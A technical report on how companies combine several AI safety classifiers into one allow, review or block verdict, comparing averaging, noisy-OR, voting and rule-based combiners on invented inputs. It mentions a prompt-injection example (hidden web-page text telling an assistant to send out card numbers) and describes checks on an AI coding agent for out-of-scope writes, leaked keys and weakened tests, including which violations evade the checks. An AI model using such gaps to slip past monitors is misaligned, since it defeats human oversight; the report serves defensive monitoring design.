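# Keeping decisions attributable when many safety classifiers are combined into one verdict

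## What detectors report and what makes a verdict attributable

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a message sent to or from an AI system contains a particular kind of harmful content, such as a request for help building a weapon. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents often apply several classifiers to each message, then combine the outputs into one decision to let the message through, hold it for a person to review, or block it. This combining step, which may be only a few lines of code, determines whether anyone can later explain why the service blocked a given message and whether an engineer can adjust one classifier without changing decisions about unrelated messages.

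A *detector* is one safety classifier, or one hand-written rule, that examines an input for one kind of problem. Many detectors return a *score*, here a number from 0 (no sign of the problem) to 1 (certain). A detector fires when its score is at or above its *threshold*. The *combiner* turns all the detectors' outputs into one *verdict*, the final decision to allow, review or block the input, or to take another named action. A verdict is *attributable* when the record shows which detectors caused it and what would have changed it.

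### Why services run several detectors

The main reason is coverage. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models (language models built to classify content as safe or unsafe) on items from six public benchmarks. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares guard models with the filters developers use to clean training data. Four such filters passed 257,210 sentences. Llama Guard flagged some of these as unsafe, and 68.6% of its flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters covers. Some of those flags may have been wrong, but the filters could not have raised them.

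No product leads on every task. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught the largest share of harmful requests, 94.9%, and flagged almost none of the harmless ones. On prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to override an AI system's instructions), a specialised detector, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless inputs. The best general-purpose language model caught 69.2% of attacks. That gap may overstate PIGuard's advantage, because Waibl and colleagues had asked the general-purpose models to look for harm, not injection. Even so, a service needs two products to get both kinds of protection at those rates.

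NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* measures the effect of adding detectors one at a time to a company-information chatbot, using 215 interactions. With only the main model and its instructions, the system caught 75% of policy violations. Adding content moderation raised this to 83%, jailbreak detection to 89.1%, and a check for off-topic requests to 98.9%, while the average delay grew from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. NVIDIA was testing its own products on a small dataset, and the results table omits harmless messages blocked by mistake, although each added detector is another chance for such a mistake.

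Combining classifiers in stages can also save computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and passing only that content to a slower model that reasons about it. In some launches, the reasoning step still took as much as 16% of total computing power.

### Labels, scores and written judgements

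Detectors have no common output format, and the form of a detector's output limits what a combiner can do with it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers models that answer in compact JSON (a structured text format), with the words "harmful" or "unharmful", or with yes or no. The firm had to convert all of these answers to a safe/unsafe label before comparing them.

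A bare label is the simplest output. The page *WildGuard*, in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library that gives many detectors a common interface, describes a guard model that answers yes or no to whether the user's request is harmful, whether the AI's response is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. The library leaves the score field empty because the model supplies no calibrated probability. A combiner can count such labels, but an operator has no threshold to tune. If the library cannot parse the model's answer, it marks the input as unsafe, a policy called *fail-closed*, and sets a separate marker for the parsing failure. An auditor needs that marker to tell a technical fault from a finding of harm.

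Other products return a score for each category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation model, includes the output for a single frame of a war film. Four of its thirteen categories, with the overall result, look like this:

| Category | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.860 | yes |
| Graphic violence | 0.377 | no |
| Self-harm | 0.001 | no |
| Sexual content | below 0.001 | no |
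| *Whole input* | none | yes |

Under the definitions above, this one model contains thirteen detectors and a small combiner that produces the flag on the whole input. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. The detectors vary in quality. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results for each category from September 2024, on a measure that summarises how precisely the scores pick out harmful text across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

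Some categories, such as harassment, apply only to text, and the model returns a score of 0 for them when it receives an image without text. A combiner that treats this 0 as evidence that the image is harmless is relying on a check that was never made. A separate output field lists the input types each score applies to, and a service should store it with the score.

Google's Model Armor returns a match state for each filter and one for the whole prompt. The example in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* comes to this:

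| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Dangerous content | match |
| Prompt injection and jailbreak | match |
| Sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment | no match |
| Malicious web addresses | no match |
| Child sexual abuse material | no match |
| Sensitive data | no match |
| *Whole prompt* | match |

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reports something between a label and a score. It assigns each category a confidence of none, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses a "filter strength" for that category. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, low strength blocks only high-confidence findings, while high strength blocks low-confidence ones too. High strength therefore means a low confidence threshold, which is easy to get backwards when reading a log.

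A detector's score may measure severity rather than likelihood. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* rates how severe content is on a scale from 0 to 7, or from 0 to 6 in steps of two. A detector can have high confidence that a remark is mildly violent, or low confidence that a passage is extremely violent, so a severity of 2 does not correspond to a probability of 0.2.

The last form of output is a written judgement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy written by the developer and the content to classify, and returns a conclusion with the reasoning that led to it. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows that software acting on this output gets a verdict of violation or safe, the full text as an explanation, and no score. The explanation helps a human reviewer, but the combiner again has only a label to work with.

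### Thresholds, false positives and calibration

Operators commonly choose a threshold by deciding how many mistakes on harmless content they can accept. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, or that a whole system blocks. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses the lowest threshold at which its single guard model flags no more than 5% of safe items. At that threshold, the model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag 50,000 of every million harmless messages.

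The false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless inputs are tested. *WildGuard* reports a rate of 1.2% on XSTest and 78.9% on OR-Bench for the same model, though both benchmarks contain harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Quoting either figure without naming the benchmark would mislead a buyer. The rate of missed harmful content matters just as much. Hu found one general-purpose model that flagged 85% of harmless content and another that flagged only 10% but missed 54% of harmful content.

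*Calibration* is agreement between scores and observed frequencies: of the inputs that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.8, about 80% are harmful. Researchers usually measure it through the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

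n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the share of the bin's predictions that were correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. In Hu's version, confidence refers to the label the model chose, so a score of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence in "harmless". If half of all predictions fall in a bin with 95% average confidence and 75% accuracy, that bin adds 0.10 to the error.

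A detector can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) places Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among the strongest classifiers it compares but finds their confidence estimates less reliable. This matters when a combiner puts scores from two detectors on one scale, because 0.8 from one may correspond to a much lower chance of harm than 0.8 from the other.

The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant fitted on labelled examples. Hu fitted one constant for each of six general-purpose models, ranging from 2.7 to 9.0, and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No label changed, because the operation preserves the order of the scores and never moves one across 0.5. Decisions can change if a service uses a different threshold. With a constant of 2.7, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.69, so a detector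 with a threshold of 0.8 no longer flags that input. To keep the old decisions, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 0.63 at the same time.

Some detectors return scores that leave no useful way to tune the decision threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Almost all of the model's scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful inputs it catches. A guard that returned its label directly had a calibration error of 4.3%, and its scores were spread out enough to tune a threshold.

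### Three tests of an attributable verdict

The first test is whether the record names the cause of the verdict. A complete list of scores fails this test because someone still has to work out which scores mattered. A detector is *pivotal* when changing its output alone would change the verdict. In the Model Armor example, the dangerous-content and prompt-injection filters both matched. If one match is enough to set the overall state, as the output suggests, then neither filter is pivotal, because removing either match would leave the verdict unchanged. Google Cloud's comment on the example mentions only the dangerous-content match. An engineer who relied on that comment and relaxed the dangerous-content filter would find that the prompt still matched. An adequate record names both filters and notes that either was sufficient, however one divides responsibility between them.

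The second test is whether someone can state the smallest change that would have reversed the verdict, meaning the fewest detectors and, for each, the least movement in its output. This requires the output, the threshold and the combiner's rule. OpenAI's example output contains no thresholds, so a developer can see that 0.377 did not count as graphic violence but not how close it was to the threshold. Amazon's output is more useful because each content filter returns both its confidence and its configured strength, according to AWS's *apply_guardrail*. If a filter at high strength blocks a message with medium confidence, a reader of the log can work out that the message would have passed if the confidence had been none or the strength had been low. By default, though, the log may omit filters that found nothing unless the customer requests the full output. An auditor needs those entries when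 a complaint concerns a message that the service allowed.

The third test is replay, which means feeding the recorded outputs, thresholds and rules back into the combiner and getting the same verdict. Rerunning the detectors on the original message is less dependable, because the detectors can change. OpenAI plans continuous upgrades to its moderation model and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Its sample output identifies the model only as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that will point to a different model after an upgrade. Amazon's output includes the guardrail version, which at least identifies the configuration. Replay also requires the original rule for scores equal to the threshold. The model on Mozilla.ai's page *DuoGuard* flags a category only when its probability is strictly above the threshold, 0.5 by default, whereas the definition used here also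 counts a score equal to the threshold. A replay that uses the wrong rule gives the wrong result for a score of exactly 0.5.

All three tests concern which detector caused the verdict. They don't explain why that detector produced its score, because the combiner receives only the detectors' outputs. If a self-harm detector returns 0.85, the record can show that this score led to the block and that 0.79 would not have, but not which phrase in the message raised the score. With a conventional classifier, there may be no rule to cite. As OpenAI explains, such a model is never given the written policy and infers a boundary from labelled examples. A model that writes out its reasoning provides more evidence, and a service can store that text with the verdict. But the text is still part of the detector's output, and a badly designed combiner can still leave it unclear whether that detector determined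 the verdict. Some jurisdictions require services to give users reasons, which is harder for a service that cannot identify the responsible detector.

### Six inputs and four ways of combining

This report compares combiners on the same six invented inputs. The service that receives them runs four detectors, each with a threshold of 0.8. Scores that make a detector fire are in bold.

| Input | Weapons | Self-harm | Prompt injection | Private data | In truth | What it might be |
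|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | **0.90** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | harmful | A request for instructions for building a bomb |
| x2 | 0.10 | **0.85** | 0.05 | 0.10 | harmful | A message urging someone to injure themselves |
| x3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | harmless | A training handbook for moderators that describes all four problems |
| x4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.90** | **0.85** | harmful | A web page with hidden text telling an AI assistant to send out customers' card numbers |
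| x5 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | harmful | A veiled request for self-harm methods, phrased as worry about a friend |
| x6 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | harmless | A question about taking a hunting knife on a train, ending "ignore my last message" |

Suppose the service blocks an input whenever any detector fires. It then blocks x1, x2 and x4, which are three of the four harmful inputs, and neither of the harmless ones. The block on x1 easily passes the second test, because x1 would have been allowed if its weapons score had fallen from 0.90 to below 0.80. For x4, two scores would have had to fall, because either is enough to block it. The service misses x5 because the relevant detector returned 0.70 and did not fire. Lowering all four thresholds to 0.5 would catch x5, but it would also block the moderators' handbook, x3, raising the false-positive rate on this tiny set from zero to one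 in two.

Blocking whenever any detector fires is only one possible rule. Four broader approaches are in common use:

- Averaging takes the mean of the four scores, perhaps with weights, and blocks the input if the result reaches a cut-off.
- Voting counts how many detectors fired and blocks the input if the count is high enough.
- Stacking trains a further model on the detectors' outputs for past inputs with known answers, and uses that model's prediction to decide.
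- Ordered rules go through a list of conditions from the top, and the first condition that the input meets determines the verdict.

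## Adding or averaging the scores

A weighted sum multiplies each detector's score by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a single cut-off:

block if w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ c

Here sᵢ is the score from detector i, wᵢ is the weight the operator chose for that detector, and c is the cut-off. Averaging n detectors means giving each a weight of 1/n. The detectors' own thresholds don't affect the decision, because only the weighted total is compared with c. The table applies an average to the six example inputs, along with a related formula called noisy-OR, explained later.

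| Input | In truth | Does any detector fire? | Average | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, bomb instructions | harmful | yes | 0.2625 | 0.914 |
| x2, urging self-injury | harmful | yes | 0.275 | 0.885 |
| x3, moderators' handbook | harmless | no | 0.50 | 0.938 |
| x4, hidden instructions | harmful | yes | 0.475 | 0.987 |
| x5, veiled self-harm request | harmful | no | 0.225 | 0.756 |
| x6, hunting knife on a train | harmless | no | 0.25 | 0.691 |

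The handbook has the highest average of the six, although it is harmless and no detector fired on it. The bomb request comes fourth, just above the question about the hunting knife. A cut-off of 0.26 blocks the bomb request, but it also blocks the handbook. Catching x5 requires a cut-off of 0.225 or less, which blocks all six inputs.

### How low scores cancel a high one

The bomb request ranks low because low scores from some detectors offset a high score from another, an effect called *compensation*. The weapons detector returned 0.90, but the other three returned 0.05 each, so the average is 0.2625. A weapons score of 1.0 would raise it only to 0.2875. With four equally weighted detectors, a single detector can add at most 0.25 to the average, and with ten it can add at most 0.1. Each new detector therefore weakens the existing ones unless the operator also lowers the cut-off.

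Compensation is reasonable in many everyday choices, such as when a low rent makes up for a small kitchen. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues that it is a poor fit for safety conditions, because meeting one condition then makes up for violating another. For example, bomb instructions are just as dangerous when the text contains no self-harm content.

Choosing better weights cannot solve the problem in this example. For x1 to rank above x3, the weights must satisfy

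0.35w₁ > 0.45w₂ + 0.45w₃ + 0.40w₄

so the weapons weight w₁ must be larger than the self-harm weight w₂. For x2 to rank above x3, they must satisfy

0.35w₂ > 0.45w₁ + 0.45w₃ + 0.35w₄

so w₂ must be larger than w₁. No set of non-negative weights meets both conditions. Whatever the weights, a cut-off that blocks both the bomb request and the message urging self-injury also blocks the handbook.

An average also makes verdicts harder to attribute. At a cut-off of 0.26, the service blocks x1 because its four scores add up to 1.05 and the cut-off corresponds to a total of 1.04. The service would have allowed the message if the weapons score had been 0.88 instead of 0.90, or if the self-harm score had been 0.03 instead of 0.05. All four detectors are therefore pivotal, including three that found almost nothing.

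Logging each term of the sum is more useful for x1, because it shows that the weapons detector supplied 0.90 of the 1.05, or 86%. For x3, the log shows that each detector supplied between 22.5% and 27.5% of the sum, so an engineer who investigates that mistaken block has no single detector to correct.

### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR treats each score as the probability that one particular problem is present and calculates the probability that at least one of them is:

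1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The result is never lower than the highest single score, so low scores no longer cancel a high one, and a detector that returns 0 leaves the result unchanged. In *Harbormaster*, Sharma (2026) uses the formula to combine reasons for suspicion about a ship's movements and notes that one strong reason can bring the result close to 1 by itself.

Medium scores still accumulate. The formula gives 1 − 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.938 for the handbook and 1 − 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.914 for the bomb request. The harmless handbook still ranks above the bomb request, so an operator who raises the cut-off far enough to allow the handbook also allows the bomb request. Noisy-OR improves on the average in this example. A cut-off of 0.75 blocks all four harmful inputs and allows the question about the knife, so its only mistake is blocking the handbook.

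The handbook's combined score is high because noisy-OR assumes the four findings are independent. The four scores probably share a cause, the handbook's discussion of harmful material, which noisy-OR counts four times. If the findings were independent and the scores well calibrated, about 94% of inputs with these scores would contain at least one of the four problems, and blocking them would make sense.

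Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, a study of how to combine a language model's readings of many documents, works through the case where every score is 0.5. Wu's results, converted to probabilities, are 0.50 for one score, 0.75 for two, 0.875 for three and 0.94 for four. Wu also points out that noisy-OR cannot represent evidence against a finding or a detector's false-alarm rate.

Accumulating small scores can make a review policy stricter than it looks. Sharma's system sends a case to a human reviewer if the combined score is at least 0.6, or if a confidence measure calculated from that score is below 0.7. Sharma calculates that together these conditions send every case scoring above 0.15 to review. Four reasons with a severity of 0.04 each would be enough to trigger a review.

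### When a sum amounts to blocking if any detector fires

Zabolotnii proves exactly when a weighted sum makes the same decisions as the rule "block if any detector fires". The result applies to detectors that report only 1 (fired) or 0 (did not fire), with positive weights and a positive cut-off. It also assumes that, for each detector, the set of cases includes one on which that detector fires alone. The two rules then agree on every case if and only if the cut-off is no greater than the smallest weight:

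0 < c ≤ min(w₁, …, wₙ)

To see why, suppose first that the cut-off meets this condition. If no detector fires, the sum is 0 and both rules allow the input. If at least one fires, the sum is at least the smallest weight, so both rules block the input. Now suppose the cut-off is greater than some detector's weight. When only that detector fires, the sum equals its weight and falls short of the cut-off, so the weighted sum allows the input while the other rule blocks it.

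A small change in the cut-off can change which of the six inputs are blocked. Suppose the service converts each score to 1 or 0 using the threshold of 0.8, then gives each detector a weight of 0.25. The totals are 0.25 for x1 and x2, 0.50 for x4, and 0 for the other three. A cut-off of 0.25 blocks the same three inputs as the rule "block if any detector fires". Raising the cut-off to 0.26 lets through the bomb request and the message urging self-injury.

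The equivalence doesn't carry over to raw scores. With weights of 0.25 and a cut-off of 0.2, any single score of 0.8 or more blocks an input. But this cut-off also blocks all six inputs, because scores below 0.8 still count towards the total.

Zabolotnii then compared the rules on file changes proposed by an AI coding agent. Three detectors checked for writes outside the permitted folders, leaked passwords or keys, and weakened software tests. The test set contained 87 violations and 87 harmless changes of similar kinds, all constructed. The correct response was to block 63 of the violations and send the other 24 to a person.

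The first comparison used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a cut-off of 0.6, all taken from an introductory example in a vendor's documentation. In that example, a 0.85 probability that a message is requesting credentials adds only 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 to the total, too little to trigger quarantine or even review.

| Combiner | Allowed, of 63 cases to block | Allowed, of 24 cases to review | Harmless changes refused, of 87 |
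|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's weights and cut-off | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Best weights and cut-off, chosen in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Block if any detector fires | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The vendor's settings did so badly because no single weight reaches the blocking threshold of 0.6, so one detector alone could never stop a change. The seven violations the settings blocked each set off two detectors, weighted 0.45 and 0.25. A violation that set off the detectors weighted 0.30 and 0.25 would have passed, with a total of 0.55. In its guide to guardrails, the same vendor checks each hazard against its own threshold, so the rule a developer builds into a product could depend on which page they read.

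Once its settings prevented compensation, the tuned sum matched the rule "block if any detector fires" on all 174 cases, including both mistaken refusals. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and cut-offs, and 30 of them reproduced that rule exactly. The agreement ended when the cut-off reached 0.25, the smallest weight, as expected from the proof.

The zeros in the table overstate the detectors' coverage, because Zabolotnii changed the detectors after a first run on the same cases exposed gaps. A second test gives a better estimate, using 124 new cases that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote from the policy and a short description of the checks, without seeing the detectors. The tuned sum and the rule "block if any detector fires" allowed the same 35 of 79 violations. The vendor's settings allowed 78.

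Some of those 35 were arguable, such as 11 that contained placeholder keys, which the detector ignores by design. After Zabolotnii set aside the cases outside the detectors' intended scope and corrected two faults in the test software, 16 of 62 violations (26%) still passed. These included passwords inside connection addresses and changes that stopped whole groups of tests from running. No combiner could have caught these violations, because no detector had found them.

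### Why sums need comparable scores

A detector with its own threshold only has to rank inputs correctly, because the operator can set the threshold wherever it works best. A sum also depends on the size of each score, so a detector whose scores are routinely too high has more influence than its weight suggests.

Recalibrating one detector can therefore change how requests rank by total score. Suppose an operator applies temperature scaling to the weapons detector alone, using the constant of 2.7 from Hu's tests. The bomb request's weapons score falls to 0.69, as before, which lowers its average from 0.2625 to 0.21. The knife question's weapons score rises from 0.35 to 0.44, which raises its average from 0.25 to 0.27. The bomb request now ranks last of the six. Moving the weapons detector's own threshold cannot restore the old decisions here, because the sum doesn't use it. Changing the weights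 cannot exactly reverse the effect either, because the scaling lowers high scores and raises low ones.

Scores must be well calibrated for their total to have a stable meaning, but calibration does not make their average a measure of danger. The average of four well-calibrated probabilities is the expected share of the four problems that an input contains. A bomb request may contain only one of these problems and still be more dangerous than a message that contains several.

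In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard was the best model at ranking harmful text above harmless text, averaged over several benchmarks, but it was poorly calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more mistakes with over 90% confidence. When the researchers revealed prompts a little at a time, the scores from existing guard models often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared. In a sum, a jump like that can outweigh several moderate scores from other detectors.

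Hu found calibration errors from 0.127 to 0.368 among five general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B, the worst calibrated, had an error of only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones, so it would add large false amounts to the totals of ordinary messages. Purpose-built guard models were better calibrated in Hu's comparison. But calibration alone is a bad basis for choosing a detector, because the best calibrated general-purpose model was the one mentioned earlier that missed more than half of the harmful content.

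Almost all the scores from the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* are at 0 or 1, so it would usually add either its full weight or nothing to a sum. The guard without written reasoning would be easier to include, since one fitted temperature reduced its calibration error to 1.5%.

Putting scores on the same numerical range solves only part of the problem. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) combines three signals about a conversation. One runs from 0 to 2, another from 0 to 1, and the third has no limits, so the system rescales them before adding. With the default weights, the sum had an AUROC of 0.523 on the second version of the test set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A search for better weights raised the AUROC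 to 0.784, but mainly by giving one signal 95% of the weight and another none.

Averaging can change a detector's role. The final version of *GuardNet* (2026), a system for detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks, averages the outputs of three models and uses a cut-off of 0.65. One of the three caught every jailbreak in an earlier test, and the design includes it as a high-recall gate. But if that model returns 1 and the others return 0, the average is 0.33 and the input passes, so the model can't block an input on its own. The paper also reports that the ensemble depends strongly on the validation data used to choose the cut-off, so a service with different traffic would need to set it again.

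### When the number of detectors changes

An average can also change because a detector did not run. Suppose two of the four detectors time out on the bomb request, leaving only the weapons score of 0.90 and the self-harm score of 0.05. The average of the available scores is 0.475, up from 0.2625 with all four, although the message is the same. Recording the missing scores as 0 would treat unfinished checks as clean results, the same mistake as with the text-only categories in OpenAI's moderation model.

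Wu analyses a related fault in systems that add up findings from several sources looking for the same thing. Let α be the probability that a source reports a problem when it is present, and β the probability that it reports one when it is absent. If k of n sources report the problem and their errors are independent, the log-odds that it is present are

prior log-odds + k · ln(α/β) + (n − k) · ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

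The last term is negative for any useful source, because a missing report is evidence that the problem is absent. A sum that counts only the positive reports leaves this term out. Wu gives an example with α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and a prior probability of 0.2. The probability that the problem is present is about 0.39 if two of three sources report it, but about 0.001 if two of six do. The sum is 2 in both cases. Wu calls this *count-scale drift*. With a fixed cut-off, the system accepts weaker evidence as the number of sources grows.

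The argument applies to three prompt-injection detectors that examine the same message, but not in the same way to four detectors for different harms, because a low score from a self-harm detector is little evidence about whether a message concerns bombs. A low score should therefore count against a high one if both detectors check for the same problem and could be expected to find it.

Hand-set weights cause another error when detectors differ in reliability. Wu's own system weights weaker findings at 0.3 and stronger ones at 1.0, with a cut-off of 1.0. Suppose four weak detectors each fire on 55% of harmful inputs and 35% of harmless ones, and each has a weight of 0.3. If all four fire, the total is 1.2 and the service blocks the input, although the findings multiply the odds of harm by only about 6. Three better detectors, which each fire on 75% of harmful inputs and 25% of harmless ones,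 multiply the odds by 27 when all three fire. At the same weight, their total is 0.9 and the input passes.

The fix is to add the logarithms in the formula above instead of hand-set weights. This requires estimating α and β for each detector from labelled examples, which makes the method similar to training a model on the detectors' outputs. Correlated detectors need a further correction so that they don't count as independent evidence. Wu derived this fix but has not deployed it, and none of the paper's experiments compares it with hand-set weights.

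### The case for sums

Adding scores can help because several weak signs of the same problem can be convincing together. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and a detector fires on 75% of harmful messages and 25% of harmless ones. If it fires, the probability of harm rises to only 3%. If three such detectors with independent errors all fire, it rises to 21%. Blocking whenever any one of them fires would block at least a quarter of harmless messages, while a threshold on their sum can be set to block only when all three fire. Two widely used security tools rely on this principle, and both assign each rule a fixed number of points instead of using raw scores.

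SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter, adds the points of every rule that matches a message and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a cut-off (SpamAssassin, *Adjusting Rule Scores*). Points can be negative, so a rule can also count in a message's favour. The default cut-off is 5.0, which SpamAssassin's configuration manual calls quite aggressive. The manual recommends 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider, and at least 15.0 for deleting messages automatically.

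The SpamAssassin manual describes a way to handle missing detectors. A rule can have four point values, and SpamAssassin picks one based on whether its statistical text classifier is on and whether it can run checks over the network. The same rule can therefore count for more when other evidence is unavailable. An AI service with optional detectors could similarly keep separate weights for each combination of detectors it expects to run.

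By default, SpamAssassin also adds a header to each message with the total, the cut-off, the names of the rules that matched and the software version. This makes the verdict largely attributable, but to reproduce it an auditor also needs to know how many points each rule carried at the time. The default header omits these points, and both administrators and individual users can change them.

The points in the log also don't reliably show which rule found the strongest evidence, though they do show how much each rule contributed to the total. According to Apache's *How are the scores assigned?*, an automated procedure sets the points for all the rules together to reduce mistakes by the whole filter. A rule for messages that the text classifier considers about 80% likely to be spam can therefore get more points than the rule for 99%. Messages in the 99% group usually match other rules as well,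 so their total still exceeds the cut-off.

The OWASP CRS (formerly Core Rule Set) is a free collection of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect requests to websites and block attacks. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* gives the default points for each matching rule:

| Severity of the rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Critical | 5 |
| Error | 4 |
| Warning | 3 |
| Notice | 2 |

By default, the firewall blocks an incoming request if its total reaches 5. In effect, any critical match blocks the request by itself, while lesser matches are added together. A warning and a notice are enough to block, but two notices are not. For outgoing responses, the cut-off is 4, which according to CRS is low enough for any single response rule to block. That setting meets Zabolotnii's condition.

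OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* warns against raising the cut-off, because different attacks match different numbers of rules. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, so a real attack can easily score 15 or 20. Only one rule may cover a rare attack on a network protocol, which then scores 5 at most. The documentation gives the example of a planned single rule against attacks on email servers. With a cut-off of 10, the firewall could never block such an attack, even with stricter rules turned on for other attacks. An AI service has the same problem if it runs three detectors for prompt injection and one for self-harm, then sets a cut-off that only the three injection detectors together can reach.

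Some vendors choose high cut-offs anyway. The CRS project criticises Cloudflare for a default well above CRS's own. Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, updated in August 2026, uses a cut-off of 25, equal to five critical matches at the CRS default points. When a request reaches the cut-off in that example, Cloudflare challenges the visitor instead of blocking the request outright.

Earlier versions of CRS let each rule block a request by itself. OWASP CRS's *Self-Contained Mode* explains why the project now discourages this and adds up the rules' scores instead. Several minor findings may justify a block when one does not, and a higher total gives more confidence that a request is malicious. Site operators can also choose a cut-off that suits their tolerance for risk. The logs are more complete because all the rules run before the firewall decides. The older mode stopped at the first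 match, so it was faster and easier to understand but recorded only the first threat it found.

Only the argument about combining minor findings and the related one about confidence require adding scores. A service can get complete logs by running every detector and then blocking if any of them fired. It can also give each detector its own threshold to match each site's tolerance for risk. CRS loses part of the logging benefit when an operator turns on early blocking, an option that stops a request after the firewall has checked only its headers. If the operator later corrects a false alarm in the headers, the next request reaches the remaining rules and may trigger further false alarms that the early block had hidden.

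CRS groups its rules into four "paranoia levels". Higher levels catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. In its guide to upgrading from version 3 to version 4, OWASP CRS (2026) acknowledges that the old total score did not show which levels had contributed to a block. Version 4 therefore logs a separate total for each level. By default, it also reports requests that scored above zero but below the cut-off, so engineers can study near misses.

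Each match usually gets its own log entry, which records the rule's number and the text that triggered it. An engineer who finds a false alarm can use that entry to turn off the rule for a single web form field, without changing the shared threshold. New rules can also run for a trial period without adding to the blocking score. Both are possible because CRS keeps each rule's result separate until it adds up the scores.

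## Letting the detectors vote

A voting rule compares each score with the detector's own threshold, then counts the detectors that fired. How far a score lies above or below its threshold makes no difference. A *k-of-n* rule blocks an input when at least k of n detectors fire, so "block if any detector fires" is the case k = 1. A majority rule requires more than half of the detectors to fire, which means at least three when there are four. A weighted vote gives some detectors more votes than others and blocks when the votes of those that fired reach a cut-off. It is the same as the weighted sum of ones and zeros in Zabolotnii's proof.

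| Input | In truth | Detectors firing at a threshold of 0.8 | Detectors firing at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, bomb instructions | harmful | 1 | 1 |
| x2, urging self-injury | harmful | 1 | 1 |
| x3, moderators' handbook | harmless | 0 | 3 |
| x4, hidden instructions | harmful | 2 | 2 |
| x5, veiled self-harm request | harmful | 0 | 1 |
| x6, hunting knife on a train | harmless | 0 | 0 |

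With thresholds of 0.8, the "any fires" rule blocks x1, x2 and x4, as before. A 2-of-4 rule blocks only x4, and a majority rule blocks nothing. All three rules allow the handbook, which had the highest average score of the six inputs. With thresholds of 0.5, the handbook gets three votes and no harmful input gets more than two, so a majority rule would block only the handbook.

### Same harm or different harms

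The majority rule does badly here because the four detectors check for different harms. As with sums, one detector's failure to fire counts against another's detection only if both check for the same harm. A 2-of-3 rule therefore suits three prompt-injection detectors, but a 2-of-4 rule over the specialists in the example blocks only inputs that trigger at least two of them, such as x4.

A service can use both rules if it groups its detectors by harm. It might block an input if two of its three injection detectors fire, or if its only self-harm detector fires. The log can then name the group that caused the block and which of its detectors fired.

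### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose three detectors check for the same harm, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

A majority vote of five such detectors would be right 99.1% of the time. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added, provided the voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

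Without independence, the same three detectors can produce very different results:

| How the errors of three 90%-accurate detectors overlap | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 97.2% |
| All errors coincide | 10% | 90% |
| Half of each detector's errors are common to all three, and it makes the rest alone | 5% | 95% |
| Exactly two detectors share every error | 0% | 85% |

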